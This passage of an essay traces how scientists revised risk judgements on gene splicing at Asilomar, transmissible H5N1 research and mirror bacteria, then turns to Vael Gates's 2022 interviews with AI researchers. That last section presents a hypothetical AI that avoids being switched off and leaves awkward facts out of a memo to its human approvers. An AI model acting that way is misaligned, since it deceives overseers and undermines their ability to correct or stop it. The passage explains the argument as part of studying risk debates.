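Mertz also changed her mind, and gave up more. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that she had not seriously considered the hazard before Pollack raised it. She already had doubts about genetic engineering, and she believed that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery benefited society. In 1972 she found a much easier way to join pieces of DNA, which might have made her the first person to clone a gene, but she sterilised the molecules instead of testing them in bacteria. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who worked with DNA that did not come from tumour viruses, later cloned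 genes and secured the patents.

### The 1974 pause

Berg first tried to examine the risks with other scientists in January 1973, when about 100 researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any virus then under study caused cancer in people, and Lewis recalled that participants felt less concerned afterwards.

Then Cohen and Boyer's method made gene splicing much easier. Scientists began asking for the materials, and some planned the same tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg told Time that he was "really shocked".

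In April 1974 Berg met six other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In July they published a letter asking researchers worldwide to put off experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that used genes from animal viruses. Berg later told Discover that the group had concluded it "didn't really know if there is any danger". The letter therefore reflected uncertainty more than a belief that disaster was likely. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, concern among molecular biologists peaked that year.

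### Asilomar and the lawyers

About 150 molecular biologists from 13 countries gathered at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether and on what terms to end the pause. They knew a great deal about genes but often much less about infection. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in epidemics of gut disease, asked members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that could cause epidemics. The panelists sheepishly admitted they had too little.

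James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now called for ending the pause without imposing the strict categories of restriction that the panel had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Cost may have been part of the reason for his shift. Watson directed Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and at the 1973 meeting he had said that the National Cancer Institute must either pay for safety measures or declare the viruses harmless.

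The British biologist Sydney Brenner promoted a way to resume experiments without first settling how dangerous they were. Researchers would use bacteria and viruses so weak that they could not survive outside the laboratory. This "biological containment" would reduce the risk even if someone spilled a culture or breathed it in.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. One of them, Roger Dworkin, told the scientists that they might be liable if their work injured anyone. He recalls in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (Dworkin, 1978) that he thought the point elementary, but the scientists found it "novel, shocking, and frightening". The organisers spent most of that night writing the conference statement, and several told him the next day that the legal discussion had strongly influenced it. Dworkin was describing his own influence, but Fredrickson, who used recordings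 and interviews, also concludes that the talks made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement.

The prospect of a lawsuit made an accident worse for the researchers without making the bacteria more dangerous. Dworkin had also advised them to err on the side of overregulating themselves if they wanted to avoid outside control. The caution in the statement is therefore an unreliable guide to how much harm its writers expected.

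The final vote is also weak evidence of what individuals believed. Participants received the 2,500-word statement at 8:30 on the last morning and had to finish by noon. Dworkin says people proposed amendments too quickly for others to write them down. Only four or five people voted against the statement, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who complained that the organisers were "railroading" the group. The statement allowed most work to resume, with safeguards that depended on the estimated risk, but kept some experiments off limits. NIH adopted it as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in 1976.

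### Why concern fell

Much of the reassurance came from closer study of K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most gene splicers used. Laboratories had grown it since the 1920s, and it had become poor at surviving outside them. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding foreign genes would not make K-12 capable of causing an epidemic. Some participants later objected that the chairman's summary played down a remaining worry that K-12 might pass its new genes to hardier bacteria.

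Some of this evidence had already been presented at the Asilomar meeting, where Anderson and a colleague said that K-12 was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson says the debate there moved too fast for participants to reflect properly on such points. The Falmouth meeting may have made a difference partly because the people considering the question there understood infection.

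Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, had been one of the most cautious people in the field. After the 1974 letter he stopped some of his own experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. In a June 1977 letter, he wrote that he had come to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and wanted NIH to relax its rules for them (Curtiss, 1977). His change of mind is more persuasive than Watson's because it came after more study of the bacterium, and because he had already shown he would stop work he thought dangerous.

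In *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)*, Berg argued that the earlier fears were exaggerated. He wrote that modified bacteria competed poorly with ordinary ones, that similar combinations of genes seemed to arise in nature, and that *E. coli* K-12 could not colonise a healthy gut. He added that more than 250 studies had produced no sign of harm.

The last of these reasons is the weakest. If one study in a hundred caused visible harm, the chance of completing 250 without an incident would be only 8%. But if one in a thousand did, the chance would be 78%, so the clean record could not rule out a rare disaster. Knowing that the bacterium cannot live in the gut is much more useful, because it gives a reason to expect the record to continue.

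NIH also tested the danger directly. Its virologists put genes from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into weakened bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. In 1979 they reported in *Science* that the live bacteria had not infected the mice. A related study, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), found that injected viral DNA was roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus at infecting mice. Mice that ate small amounts of the DNA did not become infected.

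The choice of bacteria made the main test less convincing. The historian Susan Wright found a transcript of the 1976 meeting where scientists planned the test, and the environmental magazine Grist quotes from it. One participant said that using bacteria known to cause disease would make more scientific sense but would be a political mistake. Another called the matter "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also claims that some test animals developed tumours. It wrongly states that no major journal published the results; the team published them in *Science*.

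Testing weakened bacteria was still a reasonable way to learn whether experiments under the existing rules were safe. The tests provided much less evidence about what would happen if the genes reached a hardier microbe, a possibility that still worried some of the Falmouth participants.

NIH substantially relaxed the rules at the end of 1978 and continued to relax them for years. According to the National Academies, researchers could eventually do most experiments at the lowest level of containment, although questions remained about deliberately releasing new organisms into the environment.

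### Evidence, fatigue and fear of legislation

Scientists became less worried just as politicians and the public became more so. Watson called the pause "a silly emotional response". The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered its own rules in 1976, and members of Congress drafted bills to regulate the research. By 1977 the controversy took up so much of Berg's time that he could hardly do research, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

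Berg's letters show how much the prospect of legislation affected what scientists said in public. In September 1977, Berg sent the biologist Daniel Nathans four versions of a joint statement saying their assessment of the risk had changed (Berg 1977). He added that the statement would be unnecessary if the bills in Congress died. When a new bill appeared, Nathans (1978) agreed it was time to speak publicly and suggested leaving out a reference to the public's anxiety. A year later, Berg (1979) told a senator that he was "unalterably and unequivocally opposed" to laws regulating the research.

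These letters do not show that Berg's new beliefs were insincere, because a person who honestly believes a risk is tiny has good reason to oppose an expensive law against it. Berg also changed his mind in the way a researcher should. By September 1978 he had no remaining concerns about most gene-splicing experiments, but he still thought he and his colleagues had been right to speak up in 1974, given what they knew then. But scientists who must persuade Congress are likely to emphasise the reassuring evidence and leave out the doubts.

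Money may have mattered too. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, three months before the second Asilomar meeting, and Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976. Yi describes how a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the safety rules during the commercial race to clone the insulin gene. *Molecular Politics*, Wright's history of the controversy, treats the Falmouth meeting and others like it as part of the "politics of risk assessment".

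Evidence probably explains most of the fall in concern about K-12, because it also reassured infection specialists, many of whom had no gene-splicing projects to protect. Fatigue and fear of legislation better explain why scientists announced the good news when they did and why they sounded so sure. They may also explain why some researchers, such as Watson, wanted fewer restrictions before the best evidence arrived. Waclaw Szybalski, who had voted against the Asilomar statement, thought the original alarm also had emotional causes. He said that physicists had the atomic bomb and chemists had napalm, and that biologists were "trying very hard to be guilty of something" (quoted in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Paul Berg, Nobel biochemist who first spliced DNA, dies at 96*).

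Fredrickson argues that judgements of Asilomar should ignore the fact that none of the feared disasters happened. He is right if the question is whether the scientists acted sensibly in 1975, since they could not have known how gene splicing would turn out. But decades of its safe use are strong evidence that those who became less worried were correct.

### Bird flu that spread between ferrets

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Rappert explains that scientists had previously known H5N1 to spread only through direct contact. The virus rarely infected people. It had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections, though official counts probably missed mild cases.

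The US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed both papers before publication. In December 2011 it unanimously advised the journals to publish the main findings but withhold details that could help someone repeat the work. In 2007 the board had proposed a system for overseeing such research, and according to Rappert it was still waiting for an official response when the papers arrived.

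In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment. The pause eventually lasted a year. They said they needed time to explain the work's benefits and their safety measures. The pause did not reflect a change in Fouchier and Kawaoka's judgement of the risk, since they still insisted that their experiments were safe. Berg, by contrast, had paused his experiment because he had come to doubt that it was safe.

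A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full. On 30 March the US board reversed its advice, voting 18 to 0 to support publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The December advice had been unanimous, so in about four months all of the voters had changed their position on Kawaoka's paper and two thirds had changed their position on Fouchier's.

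The votes do not show how much anyone's estimate of the danger had changed, because other things had changed too. The researchers had revised their papers, and Fouchier had clarified that ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die from it. The government had issued a new policy on risky research the day before the vote. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to give the details only to scientists who needed them. A member could have thought the virus as dangerous as before and still voted to publish because secrecy no longer seemed workable.

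Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that the meeting had been one-sided. He thought the choice of speakers had favoured publication and the organisers had been looking for a way out of a difficult situation. His complaint resembles Dworkin's about Asilomar, where a tight schedule and a text written overnight pushed people towards agreement.

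### Two groups and two estimates

The argument intensified again in the summer of 2014, after American government laboratories admitted to several mistakes. Workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, a laboratory had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom.

That July a group of scientists including the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch formed the Cambridge Working Group. It wanted researchers to stop creating new viruses that might cause a pandemic until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Its members argued that accidents happen even in good laboratories, that an escaped virus could kill people worldwide, and that safer research could provide most of the same benefits. Another group, Scientists for Science, soon replied that researchers could study dangerous germs safely and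 that strict rules already applied. Its supporters, including Fouchier, argued that dangerous viruses were likely to emerge naturally anyway, and that experiments like his could help health officials recognise them and prepare vaccines.

Each side published a calculation. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby started with records from American high-containment laboratories, which showed four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. They estimated that a worker infected with a highly transmissible flu virus would have a 5% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak that spread widely. Multiplying these figures gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of such an outbreak per laboratory per year. They then factored in how many people a pandemic would infect and kill, and estimated an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory worked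 with such a virus.

Fouchier replied that these records were a poor guide to his own laboratory because the infections had involved bacteria or fungi, not viruses, and his team had extra protection, including specially designed equipment and vaccination. Allowing for these measures, he estimated that his work would lead to an infection that spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that this is more than twice the age of the universe. Even the lower end of their own range is about three million times as high as Fouchier's figure.

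Most of this gap comes from the two sides' different assumptions about safeguards. If a laboratory has three safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred, and the failures are unrelated, all three will fail together one time in a million. But if, one time in a thousand, a worker is so tired or badly trained that all three fail at once, the risk is at least a thousand times higher. Fouchier's result depends on such accidents being almost impossible.

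His figure also doesn't account for the possibility that his method is wrong. Someone who is 99% sure of the method, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the lowest estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby is right, should put the risk at about one in a million per year. That is still low, but about 33,000 times Fouchier's figure.

The higher estimate also has weaknesses. It relies on only four infections, so chance alone could have made the rate several times too high or too low. Fouchier was also right that a purpose-built flu laboratory may be safer than average. These objections might justify cutting the estimate by a factor of ten or a hundred, but not several million.

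### Why more debate did not settle it

Years of safe work would barely help to decide between the two estimates, just as a single laboratory's clean record is weak evidence of low risk. If the risk were 0.1% per laboratory per year, ten laboratories would still have about a 90% chance of going a decade without causing a pandemic. On Fouchier's estimate the chance would be nearly 100%, so a safe decade would favor his estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

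The US government paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, for an independent analysis, which ran to more than a thousand pages. Gryphon found too little data on accidents and human error to estimate absolute probabilities reliably, so it mostly compared the risks of different experiments. Better records of torn gloves, needle pricks and skipped procedures would reduce this uncertainty without anyone having to make a more dangerous virus.

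People who agreed about the chance of an accident could still disagree about whether to do the experiments, because they would also have to judge how much the results improved vaccines and the monitoring of wild viruses, and whether safer methods would have worked as well. Rappert notes that official schemes for reviewing risky research described the steps of an assessment but not how to weigh future benefits against future harms.

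American policy has reversed more than once. In October 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments on flu and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and in December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. A broader policy followed in 2024. In May 2025 an executive order halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (work that makes a germ more harmful or more transmissible) and required officials to replace the 2024 policy.

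### Testing, testers and careers

Gene splicers could test part of what they feared without creating the full danger. They could put tumour virus genes into a weakened bacterium, give it to mice and check the effects. Flu researchers had no equivalent test, because the main question was whether the altered virus would spread between people, and nobody could ethically test that. Ferrets are an imperfect substitute for people. Making a more transmissible virus to learn about the danger also creates some of that danger. Scientists who wanted to know how harmful mirror bacteria would be later faced the same problem.

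The two cases also differed in how independent the risk assessors were. The 1976 transcript suggests that the NIH virologists who tested gene splicing had their own research to consider, but infection specialists separately checked the central claim about K-12. In the flu dispute, the leading low estimate of the risk came from Fouchier, who was calculating the safety of his own laboratory, and the leading high estimate came from people campaigning for a halt. Fouchier knew his safeguards better than his critics did, but he also had the strongest motive to trust them.

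Gene splicing was useful to almost every molecular biologist, so nearly the whole field, including the people who had raised the alarm, stood to gain from a return to normal work. Only a few laboratories made bird flu more transmissible. Many members of the Cambridge Working Group could therefore support a halt without giving up any project of their own, but Fouchier could not have accepted their estimate without abandoning an important part of his research. Motivated reasoning could have kept the flu researchers confident, but it could also have made the gene splicers relax too quickly. The gene splicers' confidence was more credible because people outside their field could check the reasons for it.

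## Why biologists gave up the goal of building mirror bacteria

In 2019 some of the leading researchers in synthetic biology wanted to build mirror bacteria, and by the end of 2024 many of them were arguing that nobody should. Like Paul Berg in 1971, they stopped because of what colleagues told them, but they did so at least a decade before anyone could have built the bacteria. There had been no accident or new law, and no experiment had shown that the bacteria would do harm.

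### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning that they can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each. For example, their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be an ordinary bacterium with every chiral molecule replaced by its mirror image. Its molecules would fit one another normally but would fit those of other organisms badly.

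Life's defences against bacteria depend heavily on that fit. Jack Szostak, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, says in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that he is "100 percent sure" mirror bacteria would resist the viruses that normally kill bacteria. Worms and plankton could swallow mirror bacteria but might not be able to digest them. In people, the immune cells that first detect an infection use chiral receptors, so they might not recognise mirror bacteria.

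Mirror bacteria would also struggle to find food, because most sugars and proteins in nature have the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness. Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, quotes Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the 2024 warning, who thinks there is enough glycerol to sustain slow growth.

Mirror bacteria could become numerous even if they grew slowly, as long as nothing killed them. If ordinary bacteria double every day but viruses and predators kill half of them, their numbers stay level. A mirror bacterium that divided only once every ten days, but whose descendants were never killed, would have about 100 billion of them after a year if the food lasted.

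All of this is prediction. McCarty and Moorhouse write in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that the first mirror cells would probably be weak and fragile, although scientists could engineer hardier ones.

### A workshop in Virginia and a dinner near Washington

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in Virginia looking for ambitious ideas that the US National Science Foundation could fund. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that mirror bacteria became a favourite. Participants hoped to use them to make mirror-image drugs, which might avoid unwanted immune reactions. John Glass, who works on synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, recalls that "everybody—everybody—thought this was cool."

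Glass also recalls that nobody in the room specialised in immunology or infectious disease. The ethicists could ask whether a new organism might be dangerous, but answering required someone who knew how immune cells recognise bacteria.

The foundation then awarded around $4 million to a team that included Kate Adamala. The project aimed to "design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). The word "safely" suggests that the applicants had given safety some thought, but they had not seen the main problem.

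That same year, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biosecurity, including mirror life. Its staff had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and a staff member had suggested studying mirror life. Esvelt was likely to take the subject seriously because he had helped invent gene drives and had then argued for safeguards on their use.

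Esvelt read about how fast microbes grow, what eats them and how immune systems detect them, and became steadily more worried. Because he was not an expert in most of these fields, he started calling people who were. In February 2022 he explained his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist and infectious disease specialist at Stanford University, hoping Relman would find a mistake.

Relman didn't find one. He went home, read more, and consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew well, hoping that one of them would. "At every turn, that did not happen," he told Ornes. Each found something in the argument that was new to them.

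### Asking specialists to find the flaw

Relman and Szostak then brought together a group, including Adamala, to see whether anyone could make a good case that mirror life would not wipe out humanity. Between late 2023 and early 2024 this became a more formal investigation. Its organisers asked specialists to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would pose an existential threat.

Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was sceptical at first. The immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape, so he did not see why a mirror shape should matter. He was right about antibodies, but when he looked more closely, he saw that the immune response could fail well before the body makes them. Other immune cells first have to detect the invader and take hold of it, and they do both with chiral molecules.

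On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. The scientists included 16 members of national academies and two Nobel laureates. Oehm says they had hoped readers would find an error, and that nobody has.

A failed attempt to refute an argument should change people's minds more if the reviewers were likely to spot a real flaw. Suppose they had an 80% chance of finding one if the argument was wrong, and no chance if it was right. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the argument is right by five, so someone who was 10% confident in it should become about 36% confident. If the reviewers had only a 10% chance of spotting a flaw in a wrong argument, the same person should become just 11% confident.

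Specialists are probably good at noticing when an argument contradicts what their field already knows, as Hand first thought this one did, but they are much worse at noticing when it depends on a false assumption that nobody has tested. Nobody has tested a mirror bacterium either. The attempt to refute the argument is therefore good evidence that the danger is plausible, but weaker evidence that it is as great as the worst predictions.

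The accounts also come mostly from people the argument persuaded. Ornes does not say how many specialists took part or how many left unconvinced, so the method's success rate is unknown. Still, the organisers tried to prove themselves wrong, and several participants would have been glad if they had. Few courses and lectures that try to change scientists' views of risk give the audience a chance to prove the argument wrong.

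### What Adamala, Glass and Kay gave up

Adamala already had funding to build mirror bacteria when she gave up the goal. She describes her change of mind as "very gradual" and says she is embarrassed that she "wasn't even the one that brought up the risks first." The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* reports that she abandoned the attempt the year before the warning. If so, she stopped before the formal investigation had finished, and the early conversations may have influenced her more than its final result.

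Glass became worried in early 2024, when Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy, visited him to discuss how someone might use his methods to build mirror life. At first he thought it could not be real. They went through the arguments on both sides, and "the more this went on, the more I started feeling ill," he says. He realised that much of his work over the previous 20 years could be helping to bring about a catastrophe. He gave up the idea of using his methods to build mirror life, but he still leads his institute's synthetic biology group.

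According to McCarty and Moorhouse, Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah, had also hoped to help create mirror life but now argues against it. He too gave up only that goal, because the warning was about mirror organisms, and its supporters generally regard individual mirror molecules as useful and safe. Oehm runs a company that works on mirror proteins.

None of the three tends to support restrictions. Adamala and Glass describe themselves as "passionate defenders" of scientific freedom who rarely call for bans.

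### Why warnings in 1992 and 2010 failed

Others saw the danger long before Esvelt did. In 1992 scientists in California made a mirror version of an enzyme from HIV. Two chemists at Purdue University, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, responded in a letter that escaped mirror life would have "a built-in immunity to attack" from ordinary life. They added that anyone planning to synthesise life should think hard about this before starting. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, recalls that *Wired* magazine pointed out in 2010 that mirror life would have no predators or diseases to keep its numbers down.

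Relman's explanation, that the threat then seemed almost purely theoretical, has some merit. In 1992 chemists could make one small mirror enzyme. By 2022 a laboratory had made mirror enzymes that could copy a gene and transcribe 2,900 letters of mirror DNA into RNA. But remoteness cannot be the whole explanation, because the people at the 2019 workshop thought the project was close enough to be worth funding, and they did not investigate the danger either.

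A false sense of safety seems to have mattered as well. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a post from December 2024, most scientists who had considered the question assumed that mirror life would hardly interact with ordinary life and would therefore be harmless. Brewster and Laskowski had started from roughly the same premise and reached the opposite conclusion. A lack of interaction is often reassuring in a single molecule that cannot reproduce, but it leaves nothing to stop an organism that can live on glycerol from multiplying. The early warnings stated their conclusion in a few words, and immunologists and ecologists had to work out the steps that led to it.

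### Which causes mattered most

The best-supported explanation is that researchers from separate fields came together. Glass says that in 2019 chemists did not know how much progress biologists had made on building cells from scratch, and biologists did not realise that chemists were making ever larger mirror molecules. Neither group knew enough immunology. Hand did, and he changed his mind after thinking through a process he already understood, which is hard to explain as deference to a colleague.

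Trusted peers probably helped, if only by getting other scientists to listen to the argument. Relman heard it from Esvelt over dinner, the specialists heard it from Relman, who already knew them, and Glass heard it in his own institute. A busy scientist can ignore a letter in a journal more easily than a respected colleague who has travelled to ask for help finding an error. But these colleagues also brought better arguments than the 1992 letter, so nobody can say how much of the effect was due to who presented them.

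Biologists had little to lose by giving up the goal, which must have made it easier for them to listen to the warnings. In the dispute over bird flu, Ron Fouchier would have had to abandon experiments he was already doing. Mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away, few careers depended on them, and there were other ways to get most of the benefits. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* describes interest in the organisms as academic. It says chemical synthesis can already meet any medical need for mirror proteins, and it identifies no beneficial use for the bacteria themselves.

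That assessment may partly reflect hindsight. In 2019 Glass and his colleagues saw enormous medical potential in mirror bacteria, even though chemical synthesis already existed. This could be an example of the affect heuristic. Giving up the goal may have seemed a small loss partly because the researchers had already turned against it.

Having little to lose by abandoning the goal cannot have started the change. Researchers had no more to lose in 2019, before anyone had spent the grant, and nobody abandoned the goal then. Having little to lose seems to make it easier for researchers to act on a good argument, but someone still has to present it to them.

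Money is the most awkward of the possible causes. Open Philanthropy suggested the topic, funded Esvelt and sent one of its staff to see Glass. Open Philanthropy, since renamed, also helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that now leads much of the work on the subject. The fund paid for the workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) and supports a policy group at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A scientist who argued that mirror bacteria were fairly safe would probably find it harder to get a grant or an invitation.

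The funder's interest explains why somebody asked the question in 2019 and not in 1992 or 2010, but it explains the answer less well. Adamala and Glass had reasons to want a reassuring result, and Relman had looked for one. The National Science Foundation, which funded the 2019 workshop, had shaped it just as much by asking synthetic biologists for exciting projects. A good way to limit the influence of either kind of funder is to pay for experiments that could produce results the funder doesn't want.

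### Zhu, Ellington and the mirror ribosome

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" because natural organisms can eat far more of what is available, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. He ranks mirror life at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity and would rather see the attention and money go to pandemics like the last one.

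Oehm's point about glycerol is a partial answer. Some bacteria can also live on carbon dioxide and other simple chemicals that have no handedness. But mirror bacteria that could grow in some places wouldn't necessarily spread everywhere. Ellington is right that much depends on competition, which is hard to predict for an organism nobody has seen.

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, questions the medical predictions in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). In some animal studies, short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. Perrin also says that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. But computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work.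 Even an effective antibiotic would mainly protect people and some farm animals, and would do little for forests or oceans.

Perrin's point about immunity is harder to dismiss. Critics also note that some sugars on the surface of cells already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and the immune system can recognise either. Ireland describes the evidence that mirror bacteria would evade immunity as less certain than the evidence on antibiotics. Scientists can investigate this without making mirror bacteria, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants for such work, and Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert there, says it "shouldn't be hard to check". The results could change minds on both sides, so the lack of such evidence two years after the warning is a little disappointing.

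Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has more to lose from a moratorium than most of the people who signed the warning. He has spent about a decade working towards a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins as natural ribosomes assemble natural ones. He argues that it could produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry can, and that building one is a long way from building a living cell. He thinks that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science" and that a broad moratorium would therefore be premature.

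Adamala would stop research before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror cell would then be fairly straightforward. Glass says that a working mirror ribosome would change the estimate that a mirror cell is 10 to 30 years away. Zhu's lab said in 2025 that it was still years from making a mirror ribosome.

The contrast between Zhu and Adamala suggests that researchers find it harder to accept a restriction on work they are already doing. But Zhu's argument is worth considering even if self-interest influences his position. A mirror ribosome in a test tube cannot reproduce, and it has a plausible medical use that mirror bacteria lack. Fady would rather nobody built one, but says he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. However, a published method for making mirror ribosomes would also be available to people who had not agreed to keep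 them out of cells.

Ellington has a less obvious stake, and he is unconvinced too. He worries that restricting research so far in advance will block discoveries nobody can foresee, as a ban on the transistor would have done. This is a weak objection to stopping work on the bacteria alone, but a stronger one to stopping work on the ribosome. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how early to stop, which depends on the value of the research as well as the size of the danger.

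### Where matters stood in late 2026

Few people now publicly defend the goal. As of July 2026, no research group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for clear "red lines" and a global forum to discuss them, but treated mirror molecules as low-risk. An American and a Chinese arms control organisation have jointly stated that mirror organisms should never be created, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026).

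Among funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation says it will not finance research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy published a similar refusal in November 2025. Britain's main public research funder has taken the milder step of adding mirror biology to its list of research with potential for misuse. Fady told Ireland in early 2026 that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet imposed even a narrow moratorium on work aimed directly at mirror life.

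Many younger biologists have barely heard of the issue. In October 2025 Zadeh attended a panel on mirror life at the iGEM student competition, where the chair polled the audience. Most had never heard the term or had come across it only briefly, even though they had chosen to attend.

A fairly small group of biologists has held this new position for about two years, and they have given up little by keeping to it. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that mirror organisms are still 10 to 30 years away. The temptation to build them will grow as they get closer. Glass can imagine a drug company someday promising to build mirror life that cannot escape, and he thinks such a promise would be worthless because "perfect biocontainment is a myth."

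Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity at King's College London, doubts that a voluntary halt would be enough. When the US government lifted its pause on risky virus research in 2017, she says, new papers appeared so quickly that work seemed to have continued during the pause. She wants funders and journals to enforce any limits. Another proposal would let companies sell mirror DNA containing a few genes, but nothing close to a whole genome.

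## Interviews, readings and talks about AI risk

John Glass came to fear mirror bacteria while two visitors went through the arguments with him in person. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, had already tried something similar with AI researchers. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 of them about the dangers of advanced AI. About five months later, Gates asked most of them whether the conversation had made any difference. Others have tried shorter methods, including a five-minute reading and an evening talk.

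### Two arguments and the usual objections

Gates found 92 of the researchers through papers at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and five through informal recommendations. Each interview took 40 to 60 minutes, according to Gates's article *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates emailed people without an introduction and paid them for their time. The interviewees were therefore probably less interested in AI risk than people who attend a lecture about it. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

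Gates first argued to the researchers that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second argument was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off or restricted. Gates gave the example of an AI that runs a company and needs approval for its plans from humans who only want to read a one-page memo. Even if nobody has given it a will to survive, the AI learns that its plans fail when people stop them, so it leaves the awkward facts out of the memo.

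The second argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals. An AI told to cure a disease and an AI told to maximise profits would both do worse if someone switched them off, so each has a reason to prevent it. Both could also use more money and computing power. The argument does not show how strong these reasons would be, and designers might be able to give a system stronger reasons to accept being switched off.

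Many of the researchers objected that nobody would design an AI's objectives that way, or that humans or other AI systems would keep watch. Against the first argument, they said that developers would solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch failures before release, and that AI doesn't need to be perfectly aligned, since people aren't either. Seventeen were more concerned about people misusing AI, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

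For each argument, 55 of the 97 people said at some point that it was valid. This count is generous because it includes people who also said the opposite. At least 15 people called the argument about incentives both valid and invalid in the same conversation. Some may have been changing their minds, and others thinking aloud.

There is slightly better evidence of people changing their minds about whether human-level AI would ever arrive. Thirty researchers said at some point that it never would, but nine of them also estimated when it might. Gates's team checked four of the nine transcripts and found that the estimates came later in the conversation, which suggests that these people revised their view. But they may have named a date just because Gates kept asking for one. The most common reason for thinking that human-level AI would never arrive was that current progress did not seem to lead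 there. The interviews took place about nine months before ChatGPT appeared, so many of the same people would probably answer differently now.

### What a "lasting effect" meant

In July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action in their work. If the four who did not reply and the 11 Gates did not contact had all answered no, the shares would still be 43% and 12%.

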